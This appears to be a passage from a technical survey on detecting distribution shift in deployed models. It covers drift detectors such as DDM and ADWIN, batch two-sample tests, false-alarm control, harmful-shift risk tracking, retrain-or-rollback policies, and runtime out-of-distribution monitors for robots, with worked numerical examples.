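Let $\delta = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 15$. While the error rate is steady, the total falls by 0.05 per case on average. After the change, it rises by almost 0.15 per case at first, then slightly more slowly as the new errors raise the running average. It reaches the alarm level after about 107 cases if errors occur at exactly the expected rate. A smaller $\lambda$ would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms. The test works with any numerical measurement, so it could also monitor the current that a robot's motor draws as a joint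 wears.

João Gama and colleagues introduced DDM, the Drift Detection Method, in 2004. It monitors the error rate as follows:

1. Compute the error rate $p_t$ over all cases so far and its standard error $s_t = \sqrt{p_t(1-p_t)/t}$.
2. When $p_t+s_t$ is lower than ever before, store the two values as $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$.
3. If $p_t+s_t$ reaches $p_{\min}+2s_{\min}$, issue a warning and begin to store new cases.
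4. If it reaches $p_{\min}+3s_{\min}$, declare a drift, train a new model on the stored cases and reset the statistics.

After 1,000 cases with 10% errors, $s_{\min}$ is about 0.0095, so the warning level is 0.119 and the drift level is 0.128. If the errors follow the expected rate, the warning comes about 50 cases after the change and the alarm after about 104. A long, stable history makes DDM slower because it averages the new errors with more old cases. After 10,000 cases at 10%, the alarm would take just over 300 cases.

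ADWIN, which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced in 2007, avoids this dilution by discarding old data. Its name is short for "adaptive windowing":

1. Add the newest value to a window of recent values.
2. Consider each way of cutting the window into an older part with $n_0$ values and a newer part with $n_1$, and compare the two averages.
3. If any difference exceeds a threshold $\epsilon_{\text{cut}}$, drop the oldest values and check again.

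For values between 0 and 1, the threshold is

$$\epsilon_{\text{cut}} = \sqrt{\frac12\left(\frac1{n_0}+\frac1{n_1}\right)\ln\frac{4(n_0+n_1)}{\delta}}$$

where $\delta$ here is the largest acceptable probability of a false alarm at any one step. The window grows while the data are stable and shrinks after a change, so nobody has to choose its length. In the example with $\delta = 0.05$, the averages differ by 0.2. After 100 new cases the threshold for the cut at the change is 0.25, so the old data stay. After about 167 it falls to 0.2 and ADWIN starts to drop them. To save time and memory, practical versions store summaries of groups of values and check only some of the cuts.

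The detectors can't be ranked by these delays, because their settings allow different numbers of false alarms. All three need outcomes to monitor errors, and a robot in service has few. *Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a partial solution, CDSeer, in which experts label at most about 1% of recent data. A second model learns from these labels, and a detector such as DDM or Page-Hinkley monitors how often it disagrees with the model in service. On a private data set from the telecommunications company Ericsson, CDSeer's precision was 57.1% better than that of the leading earlier method that used partial labels, and it needed 99% fewer labels.

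### Comparing tests on images

The founding comparison of batch tests, *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019), used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The researchers altered the test sets by adding noise to images, rotating, shifting or enlarging them, removing images of one class, or making adversarial changes designed to mislead a classifier. They varied the strength of most changes, altered 10%, 50% or 100% of the images, and drew samples of 10 to 10,000 images. All tests used a 5% significance level, and the researchers repeated each comparison on five random splits of the data.

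An image has too many pixels for most tests to work well, so the researchers first reduced each image to fewer numbers. They tried principal components, random projections, and the internal features of trained and untrained neural networks. They also tried the output of the label classifier, the network that identifies the digit or object. The table shows the percentage of simulated shifts that four of the combinations detected.

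| Test | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS on the label classifier's probabilities | 19 | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| KS on raw pixels | 3 | 36 | 54 | 72 |
| MMD on features from an untrained network | 20 | 43 | 61 | – |
| Classifier test | 1 | 21 | 51 | 67 |

The best method overall applied the KS test separately to each class probability from the label classifier. To limit false alarms from running several tests, Rabanser and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. A digit image has 784 pixels, so a test on raw pixels detects shift only if a p-value is below 0.05/784, or about 0.00006. The classifier outputs only ten probabilities, so the limit is 0.005. Its outputs also respond mainly to features that matter for recognising the image.

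Even the best method missed small changes. With 10,000 images, it missed the faintest noise in 90% of cases. It also missed a label shift, created by removing images of one class, in 93% of cases with 100 images and 30% with 10,000.

The tests also found a shift that nobody had introduced, between MNIST's official training and test sets. The sets differ partly because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. This difference didn't harm the classifier, so a significant result alone is not a reason to retrain. A later section covers tests for whether a shift is harmful.

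Engineers can easily apply the same approach to a recommender by comparing its predicted click probabilities from day to day. It misses shifts that change the inputs but not the predictions. For example, if a model predicts a 5% click rate for both old films and new games, replacing one with the other leaves its outputs the same. *Failing Loudly* also tested only artificial changes to independent images, while recommender data arrive in streams with daily patterns.

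### A recommender table with 137.5 million rows

Pullu, Arslan and colleagues at the Turkish online retailer Trendyol reported a much larger test in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026). They used a table of about 137.5 million rows that describes collections of products and feeds the company's live recommendation system. Of its 158 numerical columns, 148 contained only zeros, including those meant to record clicks. With no real outcomes to use, the researchers constructed an artificial target column.

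At first, the target was 1 if a collection had any visual similarity to its starting product, which was true of 22% of rows. To simulate concept shift, some targets were changed to follow a different rule, based on text similarity, while all other columns stayed the same. Strong drift altered 5.2% to 10.3% of all targets, depending on whether the change was sudden, gradual, incremental or recurring. Weak drift altered 0.29% to 0.57%.

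Each test used 11 columns, including the artificial target. The researchers divided the dataset into 50 batches of about 2.75 million rows and compared each batch with a fixed reference sample. The table shows the average results under strong drift for the two tests that could distinguish affected batches from unaffected ones.

| Test | Affected batches detected | False alarms | Correlation with size of drift |
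|---|---|---|---|
| MMD with random Fourier features | 80.4% | 3.2% | 0.940 |
| Sliced Wasserstein distance | 82.7% | about 10% | 0.819 |

The sliced Wasserstein distance projects the rows onto random directions and measures how far values must move along each direction to turn one sample into the other. It had more false alarms partly because its threshold was fixed in advance, whereas Pullu and colleagues set the threshold for MMD using 29 batches without injected drift. The reported false alarm rate includes those same batches, so it may underestimate the rate on new data.

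The false alarms probably reflected a real difference in the data. In every scenario, the MMD statistic rose to about 20 times its usual level in the same batch, before the drift began. Collections in that batch were 19% larger than in the reference sample, and similarity scores were 11% to 13% lower. The size of the peak suggests that it caused the single false alarm that MMD raised in each scenario.

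The KS test on separate columns raised an alarm for every batch, with or without drift, because of two columns of identifiers. These columns identified the starting product and the collection's owner, and had about 5.9 million and 183,000 distinct values, respectively. Their KS statistic was about 0.20 regardless of drift, while the target column's was about 0.06 when it did change. The test compared the first 10,000 rows of the reference table with the first 20,000 rows of each batch, and these contained different identifiers. Pullu and colleagues recommend either random sampling or removing the identifiers as a precaution, but they did not check whether either would solve the problem. A higher threshold alone would not help, because the statistic hardly varied with the size of the drift.

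Under weak drift, MMD with random Fourier features flagged none of the affected batches, and the sliced Wasserstein distance flagged them about as rarely as unaffected ones. The study did not test drift between the weak and strong levels, so it doesn't show how large drift must be for the tests to detect it. It also ran each scenario only once.

The strong results are little evidence that the tests would detect real concept shift at Trendyol. The tests had access to the target for every row, and the injected drift also changed how often the target was 1, so the tests could detect the drift from the target column alone. A recommender that records clicks could supply a real target, but only for items it has shown.

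### Repeated tests and false alarms

A monitoring system may test every column every day. Suppose it runs 14 independent tests at the 5% level. The probability of at least one false alarm on a day without a shift is

$$1-0.95^{14} = 0.51$$

Running 14 independent tests a day, each at a level of 0.05, produces a false alarm about every other day, and engineers will soon ignore the alarms. The Bonferroni correction lowers the level of each test to 0.05/14, or about 0.0036, which reduces the daily probability of a false alarm to just under 5%. The probability of at least one false alarm in a 30-day month is still 78%. To limit the monthly probability to 5%, engineers would have to divide 0.05 by 14 × 30 = 420 instead.

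The correction makes real shifts harder to detect. For the KS test with 1,000 rows in each sample, lowering the significance level from 0.05 to 0.0036 raises the threshold from 0.061 to 0.080. If the columns are strongly correlated, the correction is stricter than necessary, because false alarms in different columns tend to occur on the same days.

A fixed PSI threshold is also unreliable in small samples. Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring by drawing daily batches from 14 columns of the Adult Income data set, with no shift. With ten bins per column and a threshold of 0.2, the average number of days with a false alarm depended heavily on the batch size.

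| Rows per day | Days with a PSI alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 250 | 0.4 |
| 300 | 0.0 |

The chi-squared approximation explains much of this. With ten bins and $m$ rows, the average PSI without a shift is about $9/m$. For 50 rows that is 0.18, so at least one of 14 columns will exceed 0.2 almost every day. For 100 rows the average is 0.09, and the approximation predicts alarms on about 22% of days, far fewer than Singh observed. Rare categories could explain the difference, because the approximation is poor for bins that hold only a few rows.

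Singh also writes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms for KS and MMD, but his tables give identical counts with and without it. The software may have applied a correction in both cases, because KS gave false alarms on 0.4 days or fewer out of 30, while even a single uncorrected test would average about 1.5.

A permutation test needs enough shuffles for its p-value to be able to reach the corrected significance level. With 100 shuffles plus the original split, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01, so a test at the 0.0036 level could never raise an alarm. It would need about 280 shuffles.

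## Deciding whether a shift does harm and how to respond

A detected shift may be harmless, and retraining takes computation and can introduce new errors. Engineers therefore need to know whether the model has become less accurate, and why, before they act.

### Harmless and harmful shifts

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives an example of a large but nearly harmless shift. Two classes form round clusters centred at −2 and 2 on the horizontal axis, each with a standard deviation of 1. The share of cases in the right-hand cluster drops from 70% to 30%, so the average input moves from 0.8 to −0.8. A two-sample test would easily detect this with a few hundred rows. But the clusters barely overlap, so the error rate of the best classifier for the original mix rises only from 2.1% to 3.0%.

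The same kind of shift does harm if the clusters are closer together. With centres at −1 and 1, the best classifier for a mix with 25% right-hand cases has an error rate of 12.7%. If the share of right-hand cases rises to 75%, the same classifier's error rate rises to 26.0%. If the share falls to 10%, the error rate drops to 8.7%, so a shift can also improve accuracy.

Concept shift can ruin a model without any change in the inputs. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) took a stream of 45,312 electricity-price records, each with one of two outcomes. They swapped the outcomes from record 28,442 onwards and left the inputs unchanged. A model they never retrained made 32,430 correct predictions on the original stream and 24,714 on the altered one, so its accuracy on the affected records must have fallen from about 73% to 27%.

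A test on inputs alone can show that the inputs have changed, but not that $P(y\mid x)$ has stayed the same, which importance weighting requires. The presence or absence of an alarm therefore does not show whether the model still works.

### Tracking the error rate with labels

If correct outputs arrive after the predictions, engineers can test for harm directly. The test by Podkopaev and Ramdas tracks the model's risk, meaning its expected loss (here the error rate), in three steps:

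1. Before deployment, compute an upper bound $U$ on the model's risk from held-out source data. The bound may be too low with probability at most $\delta_S$.
2. As labelled cases arrive, compute a lower bound $L_t$ on the average risk since deployment. The probability that this bound is ever too high, at any time $t$, must be at most $\delta_T$.
3. Raise an alarm when $L_t > U + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$, where $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the largest acceptable increase in risk.

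If the risk never exceeds the source risk by more than the tolerance, an alarm can occur only if one of the bounds is wrong. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most $\delta_S+\delta_T$, no matter how long the test runs or how the data drift.

An ordinary confidence bound isn't valid under such continuous checking, for the same reason that daily tests produce too many false alarms. When Podkopaev and Ramdas recomputed a bound with a 10% error rate as simulated data arrived, it had soon been wrong at least once in more than 10% of runs.

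A simple version of the test uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent values between 0 and 1 can be from its expected value. Suppose a model makes 10% errors on 1,000 source cases, the tolerance is 5 percentage points, and $\delta_S=\delta_T=0.025$. The upper bound on the source risk is

$$U = 0.10+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.025)}{2\times 1000}} = 0.143$$

so the alarm level is 0.193. Engineers check the deployed model after every 100 cases and give the $k$-th check a share $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of $\delta_T$. These shares add up to 1 over infinitely many checks. The margin to subtract from the observed error rate after $n$ cases is then

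$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(\pi^2k^2/(6\,\delta_T)\big)}{2n}}$$

If the model makes exactly 30% errors in deployment, the alarm comes at the third check.

| Cases | Observed error | Margin | Lower bound | Above 0.193? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.145 | 0.155 | No |
| 200 | 0.30 | 0.118 | 0.182 | No |
| 300 | 0.30 | 0.103 | 0.197 | Yes |

The size of the source sample limits which increases the test can detect. An error rate of 18% exceeds the tolerance but stays below the alarm level of 19.3%, so the test will probably never detect it. With 10,000 source cases, the alarm level would be 16.4%, and the test would detect the increase given enough deployment data. Podkopaev and Ramdas use tighter bounds that adapt to the variance of the losses, which shortens the delay and allows a check after every case.

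A long period of good performance also delays the alarm, because the test tracks the average since deployment. If the model errs on 10% of the first 1,000 cases and 30% of later ones, this version of the test needs about 2,100 further cases instead of 300. One remedy is to start a new test at every time step and raise an alarm when any of them does. This no longer limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, and guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least $1/\delta$ steps. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) analyses another detection method, whose expected delay is shorter when the shift raises the loss more.

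Podkopaev and Ramdas also tested their method on altered images. They trained a network on clean handwritten digits and set a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Motion blur and zigzag lines across the digits did not consistently trigger alarms, but moving the digits within the image did, even though this would hardly affect a person's ability to read them. They also tested a classifier of colour photographs that outputs a set of possible labels. Its coverage is the share of these sets that contain the correct label, and only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently caused a harmful drop in coverage.

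### Adding guessed labels

Labelling every case is often too expensive. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, therefore use a second model to guess the missing labels, and a few true labels to correct the result:

$$\hat{R} = \hat{R}_{L} + \eta\,\big(\tilde{R}_{U}-\tilde{R}_{L}\big)$$

Here $\hat{R}_L$ is the monitored model's error rate on the labelled cases. $\tilde{R}_L$ and $\tilde{R}_U$ are its apparent error rates on the labelled and unlabelled cases when the guesses serve as labels, and $\eta$ sets how much the estimate relies on the guesses. Suppose the model's error rate on the labelled cases is 26%, its apparent rate on the same cases is 22%, and its apparent rate on many unlabelled cases is 20%. With $\eta=1$, the estimate is 26 + 20 − 22 = 24%. Poor guesses can make the estimate less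 precise, but they don't bias it, because the two apparent rates are equal on average and cancel.

The gain in speed was modest. In one test, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to images and supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled images per step. The average error exceeded the tolerance at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and the labels-only method of Podkopaev and Ramdas did so at about step 800. A monitor that Schirmer and colleagues published in 2025, which uses no labels, raised no alarm. In another test, which monitored a language model's answers to questions, better guesses led to earlier alarms. The alarm came at step 509 on average when a small model made the guesses and at step 450 when GPT-4.1 did. The limit on the probability of a false alarm in these tests was generally 25%, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays.

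### Estimating accuracy without labels

Without labels, no method can reliably estimate accuracy under every possible shift. The two electricity streams have identical inputs, so any calculation from the inputs and the model's outputs gives the same estimate for both. The true accuracies after the swap are 73% and 27%, so the estimate must be wrong by at least 23 percentage points for one of them. Every label-free method therefore relies on an assumption that rules out cases like this.

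In 2022, Garg and colleagues proposed a way to estimate a model's accuracy on new data from the model's confidence, such as the probability it gives to its chosen answer. Engineers first choose a confidence threshold so that the share of source cases below it equals the model's error rate on source data. The estimated accuracy is then the share of new cases above that threshold. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of source cases, and 10% of source cases have a confidence below 0.62. If 25% of new cases fall below 0.62, the estimated accuracy is 75%. Across several image and text benchmarks, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. The method assumes that the share of cases below the threshold still matches the error rate on new data, so it fails if the model becomes confidently wrong.

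Ginsberg and colleagues (2023) instead measure how far the training data determine the answers on new inputs. They train additional classifiers to agree with the deployed model on the training data but disagree with it on a sample of new data. The classifiers rarely disagree with the model if the new inputs resemble the training data, but can do so often if the inputs are unfamiliar. The method raises an alarm if the disagreement rate is higher than on an equally large sample of held-out source data. In their experiments, it detected shifts better than earlier tests, particularly in small samples.

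This method assumes covariate shift, because its classifiers learn from the original labels. It also shows only that the model could be wrong on the new inputs, so it may raise an alarm even when the model happens to extrapolate correctly to a new kind of product.

Newer monitors apply label-free estimation continuously, but they also rely on assumptions. Zhang and colleagues note that the method of Amoukou and colleagues (2024) assumes the deployed model's probabilities are calibrated in a certain way. Schirmer and colleagues make assumptions about the error rates of the models that supply the missing labels. Such assumptions are hard to verify without labels, so a small labelled sample is still valuable even when a label-free estimate looks reassuring.

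### Late feedback and seasonal change

Recommenders receive some labels, such as clicks, within minutes, so a site can track the error of its click predictions almost continuously, but only for items it has shown. A model that wrongly stops recommending good new products can keep predicting accurately on the products it still shows.

Purchases and returns come later than clicks, and satisfaction may never be recorded. Late feedback can also look like drift. If half of all purchases happen on the day of the click and the rest within a week, yesterday's clicks will seem to lead to half as many purchases as last month's. Engineers can avoid this false alarm by tracking both sets of clicks for the same length of time, for example by counting only purchases made within one day of each click.

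If the click rate on recommended items falls from 5% in December to 4% in January, even timely labels don't show whether the model caused the drop. Showing randomly chosen items in a small share of traffic provides a reference that doesn't depend on the model's ranking.

| | December | January, seasonal change | January, model decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended items | 5.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Random items | 2.0% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
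| Ratio | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

If clicks on randomly shown items have fallen in the same proportion as clicks on recommended ones, users are probably clicking less on everything. If they haven't, the model has become worse at choosing. The comparison needs enough random impressions. At 10,000 a day, a drop in click rate from 2.0% to 1.6% is only about twice its standard error when one day is compared with another, but more than five times its standard error when one week is compared with another.

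A site can also assign a small random group of users to a frozen model, which engineers never update, and give everyone else the regularly retrained one. If both models lose clicks at the same rate, the cause probably lies outside the updates. If only the frozen model loses clicks, its parameters have gone out of date and retraining is helping. If only the retrained model loses clicks, a recent update may have damaged it. Random assignment avoids the bias of logged data towards the model that collected them.

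### Detecting drift that the model causes

Neither comparison shows whether the model's own predictions are changing its users. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, propose an experiment for this, CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection (CB-PDD):

1. Divide the range of one feature into groups. Predict class 1 for every case in one group and class 0 in the next, regardless of what the model would predict.
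2. After a fixed number of cases, called the trial length, swap the predictions.
3. In each trial, compare the first 100 cases with the last 100 to see how the shares of correctly and incorrectly predicted cases have changed.
4. After many trials, use a rank test to check whether the two sets of changes differ.

A video site could apply the same principle by promoting cooking and travel videos in turn, switching every 1,000 visits. If promoting a topic attracts people interested in it, their share of visits will rise while the site promotes that topic and fall while it promotes the other. Summer holidays may also increase interest in travel, but that interest won't rise and fall in step with the switches.

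In simulations of 100,000 cases, CB-PDD usually detected strong feedback but often missed weak feedback. Each prediction that matched a target class increased the future frequency of similar cases by $\sigma$. When only one class had this effect, CB-PDD detected it in 94% of runs for $\sigma=0.01$, 72% for $\sigma=0.001$ and 10% for $\sigma=0.0001$. It also raised an alarm in 10% of runs without feedback, so its detection rate at $\sigma=0.0001$ was no better than chance. Across all the experiments, its false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 20%, although each test used a 1% significance level.

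DDM never detected the feedback because the feedback didn't raise the error rate. When paired with a model that caused strong feedback, ADWIN detected it more reliably than CB-PDD did, but ADWIN can't distinguish such feedback from other drift.

CB-PDD fails in several situations:

- **Rare outcomes:** It found nothing in credit card data in which 0.172% of cases were fraudulent. Windows of 100 cases usually contain no fraud at all. A recommender with a 2% click rate would have about two clicks per window, so it would need much larger windows.
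- **Fast outside changes:** Detection deteriorated when sudden shifts came more often than the predictions switched.
- **A stable state:** If the model has already changed its users as far as it can, the data stop moving and there is no drift to detect.

The experiment also requires deliberately wrong predictions for some cases, which may be acceptable for video recommendations but not for loans or medical care. Gower-Winter and colleagues had no real data with known feedback, so they added simulated feedback to existing data sets. It is unclear how their values of $\sigma$ correspond to the influence of a real recommender.

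### Choosing between retraining, alerting and rollback

Once a monitor raises an alarm, engineers can retrain the model, keep it while people investigate, or return to an earlier version. Sadeghian and colleagues combine these responses in a framework called RAR. It retrains only if a detector such as ADWIN has found drift, at least 70% of the planned training window has labels, and the model's accuracy has fallen by at least 5 percentage points. If the detector has found drift but either of the other conditions isn't met, RAR alerts a person and keeps the current model.

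In RAR, a retrained model must pass a trial before it permanently replaces the old one. It first receives 20% of cases until 300 of them have labels, then all cases until another 600 have labels. RAR rolls back to the old model if the new one is more than 3 points less accurate, does worse than always predicting the most common class, or receives inputs that look corrupted. The new model must also be right sufficiently more often than the old one on cases where exactly one of them is right. If the new model is right on 60 of these cases and the old model on 45, the new model's score is $(60-45)/\sqrt{60+45} = 1.46$, above the required 1.

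This caution makes RAR slow to respond. When labels arrive 800 cases late, collecting enough of them takes 2,690 cases, and the two trial stages take another 3,700. A full response therefore takes about 6,390 cases, so RAR can't keep up if the data change every 2,000 cases.

RAR mostly did not outperform simpler policies, although Sadeghian and colleagues expected it to. They compared the policies on 13 streams by counting correct predictions and subtracting a penalty for each action. The table shows average scores when one retraining lowers the score as much as one error, which is a very small penalty.

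| Stream | Never retrain | Retrain on a schedule | Retrain on an alarm | RAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, outcomes swapped | 24,714 | 32,335 | 31,093 | 29,868 |
| Insect sensors, abrupt changes | 171,634 | 194,122 | 187,024 | 189,793 |
| Flight delays, obvious corruption | 291,319 | 313,040 | 314,664 | 291,868 |
| Flight delays, subtle corruption | 291,741 | 324,879 | 327,337 | 301,518 |
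| Electricity, brief corruption, then swap | 24,956 | 31,687 | 31,093 | 31,300 |

At this cost, RAR clearly beat retraining on an alarm on only three of the 13 streams. Removing the trial, and so the option to roll back, improved its score on 11. The trials rejected many models that would have done better than the old one. RAR did retrain less often before the simulated drift began. On the swapped electricity stream, it retrained twice per run in that period, while retraining on every alarm did so 17 times.

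On four streams, RAR beat the three simpler policies in the table once one retraining was counted as equal to 41 to 237 errors, depending on the stream. Above about 960 to 1,980 errors, never retraining was better. These ranges came from a small decision-tree model. In a partial repeat with another kind of model, RAR did worse than retraining on an alarm in one case where it had previously done better. A company would have to estimate its own costs and test the policies on its own data.

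### Retraining on a broken data feed

A broken data feed can make retraining harmful because the new model learns from wrong inputs. Suppose a shop's price feed sends zeros for every product. The old model has an error rate of 10% with correct prices and 30% with zeros. A model retrained during the fault learns to ignore the price and has an error rate of 20% in both cases. It does better than the old model during the fault but worse once engineers repair the feed. If the fault lasts one more day and the new model stays in use for six days after that, its average error rate over the week is 20%, compared with 12.9% for the old model.

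Retraining on corrupted inputs did not have this effect in the experiments by Sadeghian and colleagues. On both flight-delay streams, the policies that simply retrained scored over 20,000 points more than never retraining. One likely reason is that the corruption lasted until the end of the stream, so a model adapted to it remained useful. On the electricity stream with a brief fault, RAR scored 207 points more than retraining on an alarm but 387 fewer than retraining on a schedule. The case for rollback after a broken feed therefore rests more on reasoning than on these results.

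Input checks are useful here because they need no labels. RAR checks for missing values, features stuck at one value, and averages or variances far from their usual levels. It flagged 99.9% of the obviously corrupted records but only 0.5% of the subtly corrupted ones, which the researchers had designed to pass the checks. After a rollback caused by corruption, RAR blocks retraining until 200 consecutive records look clean or a time limit expires.

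The researchers compared RAR's rule with a fixed waiting period of 5,000 records, using a stream they built so that outcomes were swapped 500 records after a fault ended. The fixed wait still blocked retraining when the swap came, and accuracy over the stream was 62.5%, compared with 67.0% for RAR's rule.

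## Monitoring robots for unfamiliar inputs and coming failure

Robots usually need earlier warning than the tests in the previous section can give. Tracking the error rate, for example, can take hundreds of labelled cases, but an arm about to knock over a glass may have one second left, and nobody has labelled its commands. Engineers therefore add a runtime monitor, a program that checks the policy as it runs and raises an alarm when failure looks likely.

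Some monitors test whether conditions have changed since training, while others predict whether the current rollout will fail. Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022) point out in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* that a single strange image can't establish a change in conditions, because it may be a rare event under the training conditions. The robot still has to respond to that image, so a test that compares many rollouts can't replace a monitor that works within a single rollout.

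### Scores for a single input

An out-of-distribution (OOD) score measures how unlike the training data an input is. Some scores reuse numbers that a network already computes. OpenVLA, for example, divides the range of each movement into bins and outputs a number $z_k$, called a logit, for each bin $k$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities $p_k$. The softmax score and the energy score are

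$$s_{\text{softmax}} = 1-\max_k p_k \quad\text{with}\quad p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad s_{\text{energy}} = -\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Higher values indicate a less familiar input. The table shows both scores for three bins.

| Logits | Softmax score | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 1 | 0.035 | −5.04 |
| 1, −3, −3 | 0.035 | −1.04 |
| 10, 2, 2 | 0.001 | −10.00 |

The softmax score depends only on the differences between logits, so it stays the same when every logit falls by 4. The energy score rises in that case, which is useful because unfamiliar images often produce low logits. But unfamiliar inputs can also produce high logits. If glaring light doubles the original logits to 10, 2 and 2, the image looks more familiar than before by both scores. Neither score applies directly to diffusion policies, which have no logits and produce continuous movements by gradually removing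 noise from random numbers.

The Mahalanobis distance uses a network's internal features instead. Let $h$ be the feature vector of the new input, and let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance of these vectors over the training data. The distance is

$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far $h$ is from the mean relative to the usual variation in that direction. Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, like the angles of two joints that normally bend together. If both are 2 above their means, the distance is 2.1. If one is 2 above and the other 2 below, the distance is 8.9.

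This distance is misleading when the training data form separate groups. If half of the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their mean lies inside the obstacle, and a path straight into it gets the smallest possible distance. Estimating the covariance $\Sigma$ also takes a lot of data. OpenVLA's hidden vectors have 4,096 numbers each, so $\Sigma$ has about 8.4 million distinct entries.

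For ensemble disagreement, engineers train $M$ policies from different random starting points and measure how much their actions $a_m$ vary around the average $\bar a$:

$$s_{\text{ens}} = \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\lVert a_m-\bar a\rVert^2$$

The policies tend to agree where demonstrations are plentiful and disagree elsewhere. However, they can all make the same mistake, and some disagreements are harmless, such as when both ways around an obstacle are safe. Running five policies also takes five times as much computation as running one, which is a serious drawback for a model with 7 billion parameters.

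### A test across many rollouts

Luo and colleagues designed their test for gradual changes, such as a sensor that deteriorates over months. They set aside some images from normal operation and train a small classifier on the rest to tell older images from more recent ones. They then repeat these steps after every rollout:

1. Draw one image from the new rollout and one from the images set aside.
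2. Let the classifier guess which of the two is newer.
3. Multiply a running value $M$, which starts at 1, by 1.46 if the guess is right and by 0.54 if it is wrong.
4. Raise an alarm if $M$ reaches 100.
5. Add the new image to the recent ones and train the classifier further.

After $n$ rollouts with $S_n$ correct guesses, this gives

$$M_n = \frac{e^{S_n}}{\big(\tfrac12+\tfrac12e\big)^n}$$

If nothing has changed, each guess is right with probability one half, as in the classifier test described earlier. The two factors in step 3 average 1, so the expected value of $M$ stays at 1. By Doob's inequality, the probability that $M$ ever reaches 100 is then at most 1 in 100. The test uses only one image per rollout because neighbouring images are not independent.

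The earliest possible alarm comes after 13 correct guesses in a row. If the classifier is right less than 62% of the time, $M$ tends to shrink, so the test can miss a faint shift for a long time.

The researchers simulated an aircraft that used a camera to follow the centreline of a runway. They trained on images from the morning and afternoon, then supplied evening images in order. Over 100 runs, the new test raised an alarm after 14.5 images on average. An earlier method of the same kind took 161 images on average and missed the change in 34 runs. In 300 runs without a shift, the new test raised two false alarms.

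In a laboratory test, a floating robot repeatedly steered towards a docking target, and researchers added a white strip to the target after each attempt. An alarm for unfamiliar inputs went off at attempt 21, and the robot first failed at attempt 30. Luo and colleagues argue that such early warnings are valuable because performance can collapse suddenly, as when a bolt loosens for weeks before it falls out. But the alarm responds to any visible change, including harmless ones.

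### A test based on the cost of each rollout

*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) avoids alarms about harmless changes by monitoring how well the robot does its task. Each attempt at the task has a cost between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a failed grasp and 0 for a successful one. The training method also gives an upper bound $\overline{C}$ on the policy's average cost under the training conditions. This bound is the average cost in training plus a margin, which shrinks with more training environments and grows the further training moves the policy from its starting point.

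If the average cost over $n$ new rollouts is $C'$, the p-value for the claim that the policy does no worse than in training is at most

$$e^{-2n\tau^2}, \qquad \tau = \max(C'-\overline{C},\,0)$$

In one experiment, the researchers trained an arm to grasp mugs and obtained a bound of 0.1 that holds with 99% confidence. If the arm fails on every new object, the p-value falls below 0.05 after two attempts. This takes ten attempts if the arm fails on half of the objects and 150 if it fails on a fifth. When the researchers replaced the mugs with bowls, the alarm came after four bowls in simulation and three on a physical arm. These p-values assume that the number of attempts is fixed in advance, so an engineer who checks after every attempt needs a stricter threshold, as with the repeated tests described earlier.

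Farid and colleagues tested their method on a simulated drone that avoids obstacles and compared it with two scores based on the network's outputs, including the softmax score. All three detected harmful shifts about equally well, but the output scores also raised alarms about changes that didn't affect the drone's performance. Farid and colleagues' method needs a sensor that can measure how well the robot did the task, such as a camera that checks whether the gripper holds anything. It also needs several finished rollouts, so the robot has usually failed a few times before the alarm.

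### Setting the alarm level from successful rollouts

A monitor that works within a rollout computes a new score at every step and compares it with a threshold. Conformal calibration chooses this threshold from rollouts that succeeded. Suppose engineers have 99 of them and accept a 10% false alarm rate:

1. Record the highest score in each of the 99 rollouts.
2. Sort these values from lowest to highest.
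3. Use the 90th value as the threshold.

If the next successful rollout is run under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the full set. It exceeds the threshold only if it has one of the ten highest ranks, so the probability of a false alarm at any point in the rollout is at most 10%. In general, with $n$ successful rollouts and an accepted false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the value with rank $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. A 5% rate requires at least 19 rollouts, because with fewer the formula gives a rank above $n$.

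The 10% bound holds on average over possible calibration sets. For a single set of 99 rollouts, the true false-alarm rate typically differs from 10% by about 3 percentage points. The bound also doesn't limit how many failures the monitor misses. A monitor that assigned random scores would also satisfy it, but would detect only about 10% of failures.

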